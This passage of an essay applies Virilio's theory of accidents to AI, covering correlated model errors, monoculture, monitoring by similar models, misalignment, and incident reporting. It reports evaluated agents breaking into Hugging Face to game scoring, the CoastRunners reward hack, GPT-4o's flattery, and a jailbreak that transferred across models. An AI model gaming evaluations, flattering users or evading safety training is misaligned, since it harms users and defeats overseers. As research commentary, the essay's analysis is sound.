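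If each firm uses its own recruiters, the star goes unhired only if both teams miss her. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so one of the firms hires her 84% of the time. If both firms buy the algorithm, they get the same ranking and miss her together, so one of them hires her only 80% of the time.

Each firm has to decide for itself, and its own chance of hiring her looks like this:

| The firm uses | Competitor uses its own recruiters | Competitor uses the algorithm |
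|---|---|---|
| its own recruiters | 42% | 36% |
| the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

The 36%, for example, is the average of two cases. A firm with its own recruiters gets the star 60% of the time if it hires first. If it hires second, it gets her only when the algorithm misses her and its recruiters find her, which happens 12% of the time (0.2 × 0.6).

A firm is better off with the algorithm whatever its competitor does, so both buy it, and each ends up with a 40% chance instead of the 42% it had before. The combined result would be highest, at 92%, if only one firm used it.

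The example exaggerates the harm of sharing an algorithm by assuming that the algorithm ranks a star last whenever it misses her. If it ranked her second, the second firm would hire her and sharing the algorithm would do no harm. Two firms sharing an algorithm that found her more than 84% of the time would also do better than two firms using separate teams of recruiters.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem is more general, and it requires two conditions. One is that a firm does better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. The other is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who comes first, each ranking's first choice is better, on average, than its second. Under these conditions, however good the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt and that will leave both worse off.

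The conditions don't always hold. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and in a case with 15 candidates a firm can even gain by using the same one as its competitor. The loss can also be small. It was about 4% in one case with three candidates, and in another, with three firms, the average value of a hire fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on how much a related hiring market can lose when every firm acts in its own interest, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. It leaves open whether the same is true of Kleinberg and Raghavan's model.

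In this example, two firms connected only by a supplier miss the same applicant for the same reason, which is a small common-cause failure. It is not an accident in Virilio's sense, because nothing breaks and the firms may never notice that they are hiring slightly worse people.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Firms could try to avoid this by buying from different suppliers, but that works only if the suppliers' models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models' answers on two public leaderboards, measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, where 71 models had answered about 14,000 four-option questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, which had 349 models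 and mostly ten-option questions, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Using models from different companies reduces shared mistakes only a little. On the larger leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on their mistakes about 7 percentage points more often than comparable pairs, and models with the same basic architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also agreed on their mistakes more often, even when different companies had built them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

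They then simulated a job market with 20 language models and real résumés, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of the applicants. If the 20 firms chose applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75 to the 20th power). When the firms picked their models at random, about 20% got no interview. With a single model and the same job description, all the firms would interview the same quarter and turn away the other 75%. Some of those people may have been unsuited to the job. When the simulation let firms make offers and applicants choose among them, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if every firm used the same model, because the favored applicants had several offers. Firms did best when each used the latest model from a different company, so accuracy mattered more to them than variety.

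Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether models grow more alike as they improve. Counting how often two models agree isn't enough, because good models agree whenever they are both right. So they subtract the agreement that chance would produce and divide by the most that could remain:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

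Suppose two models give the same answer to 80% of a set of four-option questions. If each is right 80% of the time, they should both be right on 64% by chance and share a wrong answer on another 1.3%, for a total of 65.3%. Their similarity is (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. But if each is right 90% of the time, chance agreement is 81.3%, and the same 80% gives a similarity of −0.07. The first pair agree far more often than they would if their mistakes were independent, and the second pair slightly less often. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence in each option.

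Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

Errors in the answer key might explain some of this agreement. Both studies used versions of the MMLU exam, and researchers who rechecked part of the original in 2024 estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contained an error. Suppose the key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 four-option questions, and two models each pick one of the three wrong options at random when they don't know the answer. If each knows half the answers, they will seem to agree on 34% of their shared mistakes, which is close to chance. If each knows 90%, they will seem to agree on 73%, because most of their apparent mistakes will be questions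 that both got right and the key got wrong. A flawed test can therefore make models look more alike as they improve. But it can't explain why weaker models, whose mistakes are mostly real, also agree more often than chance.

The models in both studies are now old, but a more recent test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), found even more agreement. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This undermines the common practice of asking several models and taking the majority answer. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 95% of the time. In the Colombian test, a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

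*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* also reports that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models was right, and concludes that the models collectively know the answers. But if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. For human forecasters it gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters' errors are equally large and average out to zero, the typical error of their average depends on the correlation in this way:

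| Correlation between errors | Reduction in typical error from averaging three forecasts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 42% |
| 0.2 | 32% |
| 0.77 | 8% |

At a correlation of 0.77, asking three models is worth about as much as asking 1.2 independent ones. But the comparison with people isn't quite fair, because the human figures come from research published in 2014, when people were answering different questions. Some of the correlation may also come from the events themselves. If two excellent forecasters both put the chance of rain at 70%, they will both be wrong by the same amount when it stays dry.

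Two other studies from 2026 help to explain where shared errors come from. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) had each model answer difficult science questions five times, which gives 25 pairings of answers per question for any two models. It leaves out the pairings in which both models are right, and its score is the share of the rest in which both give the same wrong answer. Suppose option B is wrong, one model chooses it four times out of five, the other chooses it three times, and both are otherwise right. Then both choose B in 12 of the 25 pairings and both are right in two, so the score is 12 out of 23, or 52%. According to the title, differences in the processes behind the models' answers predict how often they fail together. If that holds up, a buyer could choose models that are likely to fail separately.

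Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, is more skeptical. Across 24 models, the largest pattern in which questions went right or wrong together, apart from general skill, came from a preference for certain answer letters. When the options were reordered, the pattern stayed with the letter rather than the question, and it depended mostly on one very small model. Ali didn't measure the same thing as Kim and colleagues, but anyone who counts shared wrong answers should shuffle the options first. In his tests of single models, using the same random seed or the same worked examples for every question in a run produced a pattern across the answers. He detected no pattern when the model drew each answer independently.

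Different models make many of the same mistakes, though how many depends on the test. These measurements come mainly from multiple-choice exams, and nobody has shown that the same models would share errors equally often while running a warehouse or treating patients.

### Faster than anyone can check

Automated systems can also go wrong together without sharing a flaw. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on developmental biology. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, perhaps because that seller didn't own a copy and would have had to buy one to fill an order. Each rule was reasonable alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27% a round, and the higher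 price reached $23,698,655.93 before somebody stepped in.

The programs changed their prices about once a day. A price starting at $100 would take 52 rounds to get that high, so the sellers would have had almost two months to notice. If the programs had updated every second, the same rise would have taken less than a minute.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions, are much harder to watch. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each takes an action every ten seconds. That makes 6,000 actions a minute. If a person needs half a minute to check one action, checking them all would take 3,000 people. The company could have people check only the risky actions, but it would usually need another AI model to identify them.

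Correlated errors matter most when one model checks another, because a model that shares another's misconceptions will approve its mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. One grader, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a bigger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine graders gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that graders marked weaker models too high and stronger models too low, because they rejected correct answers to questions they would have got wrong themselves. Grading exam answers isn't the same as spotting a dangerous action, but a company that has one model watch another should find out how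 often both are wrong about the same thing.

The AI researcher Lewis Hammond and his colleagues argued in 2025 that groups of advanced agents can fail in three ways. Agents with the same goal may get in each other's way, agents with different goals may fight, and agents that are supposed to compete may cooperate against everyone else. Testing each agent separately could miss all three. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored.

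Financial regulators worry about both shared models and speed. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk, and that AI trading systems might take similar positions and then all sell in a crisis. It also said a trading system could learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. The committee was describing what could happen, not a crash that AI had caused.

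However, some evidence suggests that AI systems may be less likely than people to follow the crowd. In 2025 the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee put language models through versions of a classic trading experiment, in which each trader has some private information and can see what others have done. Human traders sometimes ignore their own information and copy the others. The models relied on their own information more than people did, which could mean fewer bubbles, but they could still follow the crowd when the researchers told them to aim for profit.

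But traders can end up on the same side without herding, in the sense of copying others. If a hundred funds give the same news to the same model, they may all sell without looking at one another. The experiment is reassuring about imitation but provides little evidence about shared misreadings, which the studies of correlated errors suggest we should expect. Regulators could test for this by giving the same invented news to many firms' systems and counting how many would sell.

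### Accident theory reaches AI

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI in 2018. He argued that even AI systems with narrow tasks are prone to normal accidents, because they are hard to understand, connected to other systems, and often competing with one another. An error could then spread before anybody detected it.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, combined normal-accident theory with high-reliability theory. One of their best examples comes from the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers built controllers that adjusted themselves to the machines they ran. Some worked well for a long time, suddenly began to swing back and forth, and then settled down again. While the machine ran calmly and looked safe, the controller got too little information to keep its settings accurate, so they drifted until the swings began. The swings supplied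 the missing information, and the controller corrected itself.

They also warn that tools for explaining an AI system's behavior can mislead people, as the valve light did at Three Mile Island. One experimental household robot gave the right reason for its failures about 90% of the time. Its explanations help a user who knows they can be wrong, but a user who trusts them completely will look for the problem in the wrong place about one time in ten.

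Williams and Yampolskiy write that any system will produce normal accidents at a large enough scale, whereas Perrow exempted simple and loosely coupled ones. Perrow's version is more useful for AI because the same model can belong in different parts of his chart. A chatbot that suggests recipes is loosely coupled, since the cook can ignore a bad idea. An agent that pays invoices is more tightly coupled if the money leaves the account before anyone reads the invoice. A company can therefore make the agent safer by adding a delay before the payment, without changing the model.

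A review of a public database of AI incidents found some degree of malicious intent in only eight of 92. Four years later, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) put the database at more than 1,000 incidents. Neither number gives a rate, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how often people used the systems without trouble.

A newer paper deals with the companies that build AI instead of the systems themselves. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, take up Vaughan's explanation of Challenger and look for the same drift in AI companies. They name four causes:

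- Competition makes safety work look like a delay, so people who urge caution have to prove their case.
- Each release without a disaster makes the next one easier to approve.
- Warnings don't reach the people who decide, because safety teams and managers work in different parts of the company.
- Outside oversight weakens, since the companies largely write and enforce their own safety rules.

Their best illustration of the last point is the Boeing 737 MAX. Software that could push the plane's nose down relied on a single sensor, and Boeing gave the software more power as the design progressed. Boeing employees, acting for the Federal Aviation Administration, did much of the safety work that the agency was supposed to oversee. When some of the agency's engineers objected, its managers overruled them. Barkett and colleagues see a similar arrangement in AI, where companies define, run and enforce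 the tests meant to restrain them. Owen, a former British intelligence officer who also starts from Virilio, thinks the race to build AI isn't worth the risk.

The evidence for drift is suggestive at best. Barkett and colleagues chose their three historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which means that all three ended badly. They left out companies that faced the same pressures but never had a disaster. They admit that what they see in AI companies is also consistent with organizations learning on the job, and that "consistency is not proof". They propose a good test, which is to look at what happened before each revision of a company's published safety policies. The company is probably learning if its rules change after new safety findings, and probably drifting if they loosen after a competitor releases a model.

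### Is a wrong goal an accident?

In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Players were supposed to finish the race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The system found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% higher than human players.

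AI researchers call this misalignment. Grey and Segerie describe a misaligned system as one that works exactly as programmed but pursues goals that conflict with what people wanted. They distinguish misalignment from misuse, in which somebody uses AI to do harm, and from systemic risks, which come from the way AI fits into society. They say accidents can make any of the three worse.

A system that skillfully pursues a wrong goal doesn't fit Perrow's definition of a normal accident, in which small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. In the boat race, nothing failed, and a single system did very well at the task its designers had mistakenly given it. More slack or simpler connections wouldn't have changed that task. Misuse fits even less well, because the harm is intended. A normal accident could still contribute to either, for instance if several safeguards interacted in a way that let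 a system out of its test environment.

It is hard to decide whether misalignment supports Virilio's claim. A ship can sink, but it can't pursue the wrong destination on its own. Misalignment is arguably the specific accident of AI, because this kind of failure hardly existed before the technology. On this reading, AI is one of the better examples of his claim. A critic could answer that people failed each other in this way long before computers, when a servant or an official followed an order to the letter and ruined its purpose.

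Virilio would probably have counted misuse as an accident too. He called September 11 an accident, although the hijackers had planned it, and Bashir reads him as saying that an invention carries its accident partly because people will use it in ways the inventor never imagined. But if deliberate harm counts, the word covers even a burglary committed with a crowbar, and it no longer helps anybody decide what to fix. Developers have to specify and test goals better to prevent misalignment, but that does nothing to stop a criminal. Preventing misuse requires controlling who has access and catching offenders.

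Shared models are a closer fit. When many organizations depend on one model, or on several with the same blind spots, they can all fail at once, like the hospital generators that draw on one fuel tank.

### Recalling a bad model

Central control also makes some AI failures easy to fix. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered its users and encouraged bad ideas. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so this was a large common-cause failure. OpenAI began to restore the previous version on April 28 and finished in about a day, without anyone having to go to individual computers to fix them, as CrowdStrike's customers had to.

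The episode also shows that a staged release can fail to protect users if the trial doesn't measure the right thing. OpenAI first tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, probably because it flattered them. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

A trial release also catches frequent failures better than rare ones. Suppose a model has 10 million conversations a day and goes badly wrong in one out of a million. A one-day trial on 1% of users covers 100,000 conversations and has only about a 10% chance of including even one failure. After full release, there will be about ten a day. A longer trial would help, but a flaw that appears only under unusual conditions, such as a market crash, could go unnoticed even in a year-long trial.

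Barkett and colleagues also think a company repeats NASA's mistake with Challenger if it lets a release go ahead unless someone shows that it is failing. They want each stage to require positive evidence of safety, and they want the people who can stop a release to be independent of those who want to ship it.

Restoring an old model has limits too. It can't undo what an agent has already done, such as sending money or deleting files that have no backup. It also works only if the company still controls the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can keep a copy. These developers can offer a corrected version but can't make people install it. However, people who run their own copies don't all receive a faulty update at the same time.

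Variety also gives some protection, but the studies of shared mistakes show that it gives less than the number of suppliers suggests. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found text that made open models ignore their safety training, then tried it on commercial models they had not used to develop it. It worked about two-thirds of the time on Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. A company that relied on both models would have shared this weakness with many others mainly where it used PaLM 2.

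Using a variety of models helps most when there is a way other than voting to tell which answer is right. If a company has 15 models write a program and only one version passes a thorough set of tests, it can use that version even if the other 14 share the same bug. A lawyer asking about Colombian law has no such test and would do better to ask the most accurate model and then look up the statute.

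## What did Virilio want done, and would it help?

In 1986 Virilio proposed something close to testing a program until it fails, before anybody depends on it. His slogan was that people should expose the accident in order not to be exposed to it, a play on a French verb that means both to exhibit something and to put somebody at risk. He explained to Wilson that a painter exposes his work, and a pedestrian who doesn't look exposes himself to the traffic.

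### The museum of accidents

Virilio complained that science museums show only the machines that worked, as if science advanced by hiding its mistakes. He wanted a museum that offered proof by failure, much as the philosopher Karl Popper wanted scientists to try to refute a theory instead of collecting successes for it. Virilio thought it odd for the new museum at La Villette to celebrate rational planning, because it occupied the shell of a giant slaughterhouse hall that the authorities had abandoned in the 1970s after enormous cost overruns.

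His model was the simulator, which he valued because it counters habit. He argued that routine makes people trust a machine too much, and he blamed the Challenger disaster on NASA's complacency. He wanted visitors to see things as they break, through very fast film and computer images, rather than a hall of wreckage, which he thought would only feed morbid curiosity.

Simulators have worked well for training pilots. From 1964 to 1985, wind shear (a sudden change in the wind, most dangerous near the ground) caused or contributed to 26 airliner accidents in the United States, which killed 620 people. After a crash at Dallas in 1985, regulators required airlines to train pilots for wind shear in simulators and to install warning equipment. Such crashes have been rare in the country since the mid-1990s, though the equipment has probably helped as much as the training.

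But a museum visitor who watches a reactor explode on a screen can't practice a response, the way a pilot learns what to do with the controls by rehearsing wind shear. The visitor can at most vote or complain in a better-informed way.

Virilio ended the 1986 essay by saying that television was already the museum of accidents. By 2002 he was less satisfied with it. In the catalogue essay for his exhibition, he accused Western television of "censorship by illumination", meaning that it repeats disasters until viewers can no longer see them properly. A real museum would therefore have to give people the time to think that the evening news doesn't.

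He got his chance with *Unknown Quantity*, an exhibition at the Fondation Cartier, an art foundation in Paris, that ran from November 29, 2002, to March 30, 2003. According to the foundation's page on the exhibition, it was meant to open a discussion, not to give a history of accidents. Upstairs, the sculptor Nancy Rubins hung a huge cluster of scrapped airplane parts, and the architect Lebbeus Woods used 900 thin aluminum rods to trace how pieces of the building would fall if it collapsed. The films downstairs showed disasters, including the Challenger explosion, the Tenerife crash and the wreck of the oil tanker Amoco Cadiz.

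PopMatters' reviewer thought the catalogue rescued such pictures from the routine of the news and let people look at them again. But Sven Sterken, who reviewed the exhibition in *Ce qui arrive*, wrote that most visitors had already seen the footage on television, and that showing it in endless loops indulged their voyeurism without leading to further inquiry. The centerpiece was a filmed conversation about Chernobyl between Virilio and the writer Svetlana Alexievich, which Sterken could take in only by reading it in the catalogue, Fondation Cartier's *Unknown Quantity* (2002). In *Joseph Nechvatal on "Ce qui arrive" / "Unknown Quantity"*, a New York artist who had lived near the World Trade Center called the show irresponsible for treating its destruction as an accident. The first thing he saw downstairs was a large projection of the smoking ruins, exactly what Virilio had said in 1986 such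 a museum should avoid.

Nobody built the permanent museum that Virilio wanted, but an airline has something like it. In 2006 Japan Airlines opened a center near Tokyo's Haneda airport that displays wreckage from its 1985 crash, which killed 520 people. Staff visit it as part of their training. In January 2024 one of the company's jets hit a coast guard plane on a runway at Haneda and was destroyed by fire. All 379 people aboard the jet escaped, but five of the six on the coast guard plane died. No one can say how much the center contributed to the evacuation, but the staff who visited it, unlike Virilio's visitors, could use what they saw in their jobs.

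### The university of disaster

A few years after the exhibition, Virilio began calling for a "university of disaster". According to Lacy's *The University of Disaster*, this idea seems to have displaced the museum in his thinking. Virilio made the case for it in his own book of that name, and again on French radio in January 2009, in an interview published as *Il faudra demain une politique rythmologique* (Mercier, 2010). The university would do a "crash test" of progress, much as a carmaker may deliberately crash 400 cars a year to make its vehicles safer. Scholars from every discipline would study the damage that industry and instant communication had done, as well as biotechnology, preferably before it caused a catastrophe.

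His precedent was the founding of the universities of Bologna and Paris around 1200, which he called a response to the great fear of the year 1000. He conceded that the fear was a little exaggerated, but the dates are a bigger problem, since the universities were founded two centuries later. Antoine Mercier, the interviewer, made a better objection, that this time the car in the crash test has real people in it. Virilio agreed. A carmaker can wreck a prototype and change the design, but there is no test version of the economy.

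Virilio said he would not set up the university himself, and he was a poor judge of which existing institutions resembled it. In *L'administration de la peur* (Virilio, 2010), he praised a new "university of singularity" at NASA for stressing human limits and trying to stop technical hubris. This was evidently Singularity University, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had founded to promote rapidly accelerating technologies. That aim was sharply opposed to Virilio's views. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, an interdisciplinary centre founded in 2012, is much closer to what he described.

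### Was he against technology?

Virilio did not, in general, want people to give up technology. He told Dumoucel in 2010 that he had never wanted to go back to the past, and that he objected to the propaganda for progress. He told Armitage that he was an Apple fan and objected to the logic behind technology, not to technology itself. By 2010 he had no car, television, computer or cell phone, but he didn't ask anybody to copy him. When Dumoucel asked whether she should throw her MacBook out the window, he said it wasn't a question for individuals.

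He did oppose some technologies outright. He campaigned against nuclear weapons and rejected any attempt to improve human beings by genetic engineering.

It is harder to settle whether he was a prophet of doom. Loeb, in Real Life, quotes him denying it to Petit and explaining that he wore "Cassandra's mask" because so few others would paint a dark picture. But he forecast that only an integral ecological accident would end technical modernity, which is prophesying doom in the ordinary sense. He could answer that the end of modernity isn't the end of humanity, and he did tell Dumoucel that the apocalypse was possible but not certain. He also told Mercier that catastrophe, not people, stops acceleration, and that people then have to back away from the wall and learn from the collision. That is hard to reconcile with his proposals, because if he was right, a museum or university that studies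 accidents beforehand would achieve very little.

Hill (2020), in *Speed and Pessimism*, defends Virilio's gloom as a method. On this reading, Virilio described and exaggerated the worst possibilities so that people would reject them and keep what was good. Trémeau, in *Paul Virilio/La Pensée exposée*, also says that Virilio exaggerated openly. But when someone exaggerates every warning, listeners can't tell which ones to act on.

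Armitage's students kept asking what they should do about the problems Virilio described. Virilio answered that politics had disappointed him and that he worked with homeless people instead, including three years on a government housing committee. This was probably the most practical thing he did about technology, since he thought automation and companies moving abroad had ruined many of these people's lives.

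### Ellul and the neo-Luddites

Virilio told Armitage that he saw links between his work and that of Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French sociologist and Protestant theologian. Ellul argued in the 1950s that modern societies look for the most efficient method in everything, from factories to advertising, and that nobody controls the search. He later wrote that every technical advance brings harm along with its benefits, and that people can't foresee all its effects. Virilio similarly held that inventing the ship also meant inventing the shipwreck. But Ellul's theory also covers slow techniques, such as filing systems, and Virilio had little to say about those.

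The neo-Luddites took their name from the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. In a 1990 manifesto for the movement, the American psychologist Chellis Glendinning proposed dismantling nuclear, chemical, genetic-engineering, television, electromagnetic and computer technologies. Virilio shared her premises, that technologies are political and that their convenience to one user is a poor measure of their worth, but he didn't share her remedy. In *L'administration de la peur*, Virilio, who called himself a "revelationary" instead of a revolutionary, rejects any program that begins and ends with opposing progress. He has reservations even about degrowth, the proposal that rich economies should shrink.

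Her program is clear, but carrying it out in full would be disastrous, since synthetic fertilizer helps to feed roughly half the people alive. Virilio told Dumoucel that resistance meant refusing to "collaborate," a word he took from the German occupation, but he didn't explain what refusing would involve. He also never sorted technologies, as Perrow did, into those to abandon, restrict or tolerate.

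### How much should a warning count?

The German philosopher Hans Jonas offered a principle that supports Virilio's pessimism. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), which Loeb quotes in *Real Life*, Jonas wrote that people should give more heed to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of bliss. He thought people may gamble with what is theirs, but nobody has the right to risk the existence of humanity.

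Suppose a technology would save 100,000 lives a year for 50 years, or five million in all, but might kill all eight billion people alive. If the chance of that is one in 10,000, the average loss is 800,000 lives, and someone who goes by averages will accept the technology. If the chance is one in 1,000, the average loss is eight million, and the same person will refuse it. Jonas would refuse it in both cases. His rule has an advantage, because nobody can tell a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000 for an accident that has never happened.

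But anyone can predict a catastrophe, so someone has to check whether the prediction is credible. Virilio told Dumoucel that he was writing a book attacking the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and he repeated some opponents' question about what right the physicists had to risk creating a black hole. The question was fair, and the physicists had an answer. Cosmic rays, often with more energy than the collider produces, have been striking the Earth for billions of years without destroying it.

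In the same interview Virilio agreed with Jonas but rejected the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a serious risk before anyone has proved it. He thought "extra measures of caution" let companies carry on much as before. He may have been right about some companies, but a doubtful warning often justifies only a limited measure.

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher, started from a different problem, that people can know a disaster is coming and still not believe it. His "enlightened doomsaying", set out in a 2002 book, asks them to treat the disaster as a fixed part of the future and to look back from it at what they are doing now. But if the warning works, the disaster doesn't happen and the prediction was false, and people who expect that won't take it seriously. Dupuy's solution is to leave a small uncertainty in the prediction. It says that the disaster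 will happen unless an accident prevents it, and people then act to bring that accident about. The idea describes how a widely believed threat with a known date can move people to act, as the year 2000 problem did, but it doesn't help them choose which of a hundred threats to act on. When the interviewer in *L'administration de la peur* quoted Dupuy, Virilio didn't take up the point.

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky opposed this way of thinking. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he argued that people who demand proof of safety before a trial give up the safety a new technology would have brought. Since nobody can foresee most dangers, he wanted many small trials, quick correction of mistakes and enough wealth in reserve to recover from them.

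A later case fits his argument well. In 1999 the maker of a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea, withdrew it in the United States because it caused a dangerous bowel obstruction in about one infant in 10,000. Rotavirus killed only a few dozen American children a year, so the withdrawal made sense there. Worldwide, the virus killed about one child in 300. For every 10,000 children, a vaccine that prevented half of those deaths would have saved about 17 lives and caused about one obstruction. But poorer countries were reluctant to use a vaccine that the United States had abandoned, and replacements arrived only in 2006.

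Wildavsky's method of trial and error works only if the first error is survivable. When an error reaches everyone at once, as CrowdStrike's did, there is no small trial to learn from. A staged release restores the small trial by sending software to a few users first, so followers of Wildavsky and Jonas could agree on releasing software this way.

But some harms appear only at full scale. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use around 1930 as a safe replacement for refrigerants that poisoned people or caught fire. A trial in a thousand kitchens would have shown no harm. The damage to the ozone layer came from the total amount released worldwide over decades, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone hole to close only around the 2060s. Chemists worked out the danger from theory in 1974, eleven years before anyone reported the hole. Virilio's university would have been useful for that kind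 of work.

### Does reporting accidents prevent them?

In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after a misunderstanding, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier a United crew had nearly hit the same mountain for a similar reason. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots hadn't heard about it. In response, the Federal Aviation Administration set up a confidential reporting system in 1976 and had NASA run it, so that pilots wouldn't have to report their mistakes to the agency that punishes them. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

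Aviation also has independent investigators. The US National Transportation Safety Board looks for causes and publishes its findings, but it can only recommend changes. The United States created a similar board for cyberattacks and software flaws in 2022, but the government dismissed its members in January 2025. The fullest public accounts of the failures at CrowdStrike, Amazon and Cloudflare therefore come from the companies themselves.

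For AI, the public incident database relies largely on news stories, so it misses most near misses, which are what pilots mainly report. Two laws now require companies to report:

- **The EU's AI Act** gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died and two if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission moved to postpone them, to December 2027 or later. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.
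- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are confidential, and the office is to publish anonymous summaries from 2027.

Both laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred. California's definition covers a loss of control that injures or kills someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, even if no one is hurt, but it leaves out most other near misses. California's law also fines companies for not reporting, whereas the American aviation system rewards people who report.

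Protecting people from punishment brings in more reports, but the evidence that reporting prevents accidents is mixed. After Denmark gave its air traffic controllers this protection in 2001, their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses that had obviously been dangerous, but not after near misses that had looked harmless. A 2015 study of English hospitals found no link between how many incidents they reported and how many patients died. Reporting may have contributed to the long fall in aviation's death rate, but engines, radar and training improved over the same decades. Reports probably help when somebody recognizes the danger in them and has the power to change something, as was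 the case at Japan Airlines' center but not at Virilio's exhibition.

### Which remedy for which failure?

Virilio offered one remedy, knowledge, for every kind of accident. Engineers and regulators have more specific ones, and each has a price.

**Diversity protects against failures that share a common cause.** Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, and each software supplier has a 1% chance per year of sending an update that crashes every machine running its software.

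| Arrangement | Chance that some machines crash | Chance that all crash | Average crashes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| one supplier | 1% | 1% | 10 |
| two suppliers that share half their flaws | 1.5% | 0.5% | 10 |
| two suppliers with nothing in common | 2% | 0.01% | 10 |

Adding a second supplier makes total failure rarer and partial failure more common, without reducing the average damage. The company also has to pay for two contracts and two sets of skills. This is worthwhile for a hospital that can move patients to working machines, but not for an office that can close for the day. It is also hard to find suppliers whose failures are independent. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same program separately and tested each version a million times. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, and AI models now do too.

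**Slack and separation work against cascades.** Virilio liked to cite the retailers' motto of tight flow and zero stock. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota had suppliers hold several months' supply of computer chips, which meant paying for parts that sat on shelves. When chips ran short in early 2021, Toyota kept building cars while its rivals closed factories, but by September it had to cut production too. Separation can give more complete protection. In August 2003, a blackout spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario, cutting power to about 50 million people. Neighboring Quebec kept its lights on because it trades power through converters that don't pass on most disturbances. The converters are expensive and limit how much power Quebec can import in an emergency. They also didn't help in January 1998, when an ice storm brought down Quebec's own lines.

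Deposit insurance is the usual remedy when depositors might all panic at the same rumor, because people whose money is safe have no reason to run. The drawback is that banks can take bigger risks with money their customers have stopped watching. At Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, most deposits were over the insured limit, and customers asked to withdraw $42 billion in one day.

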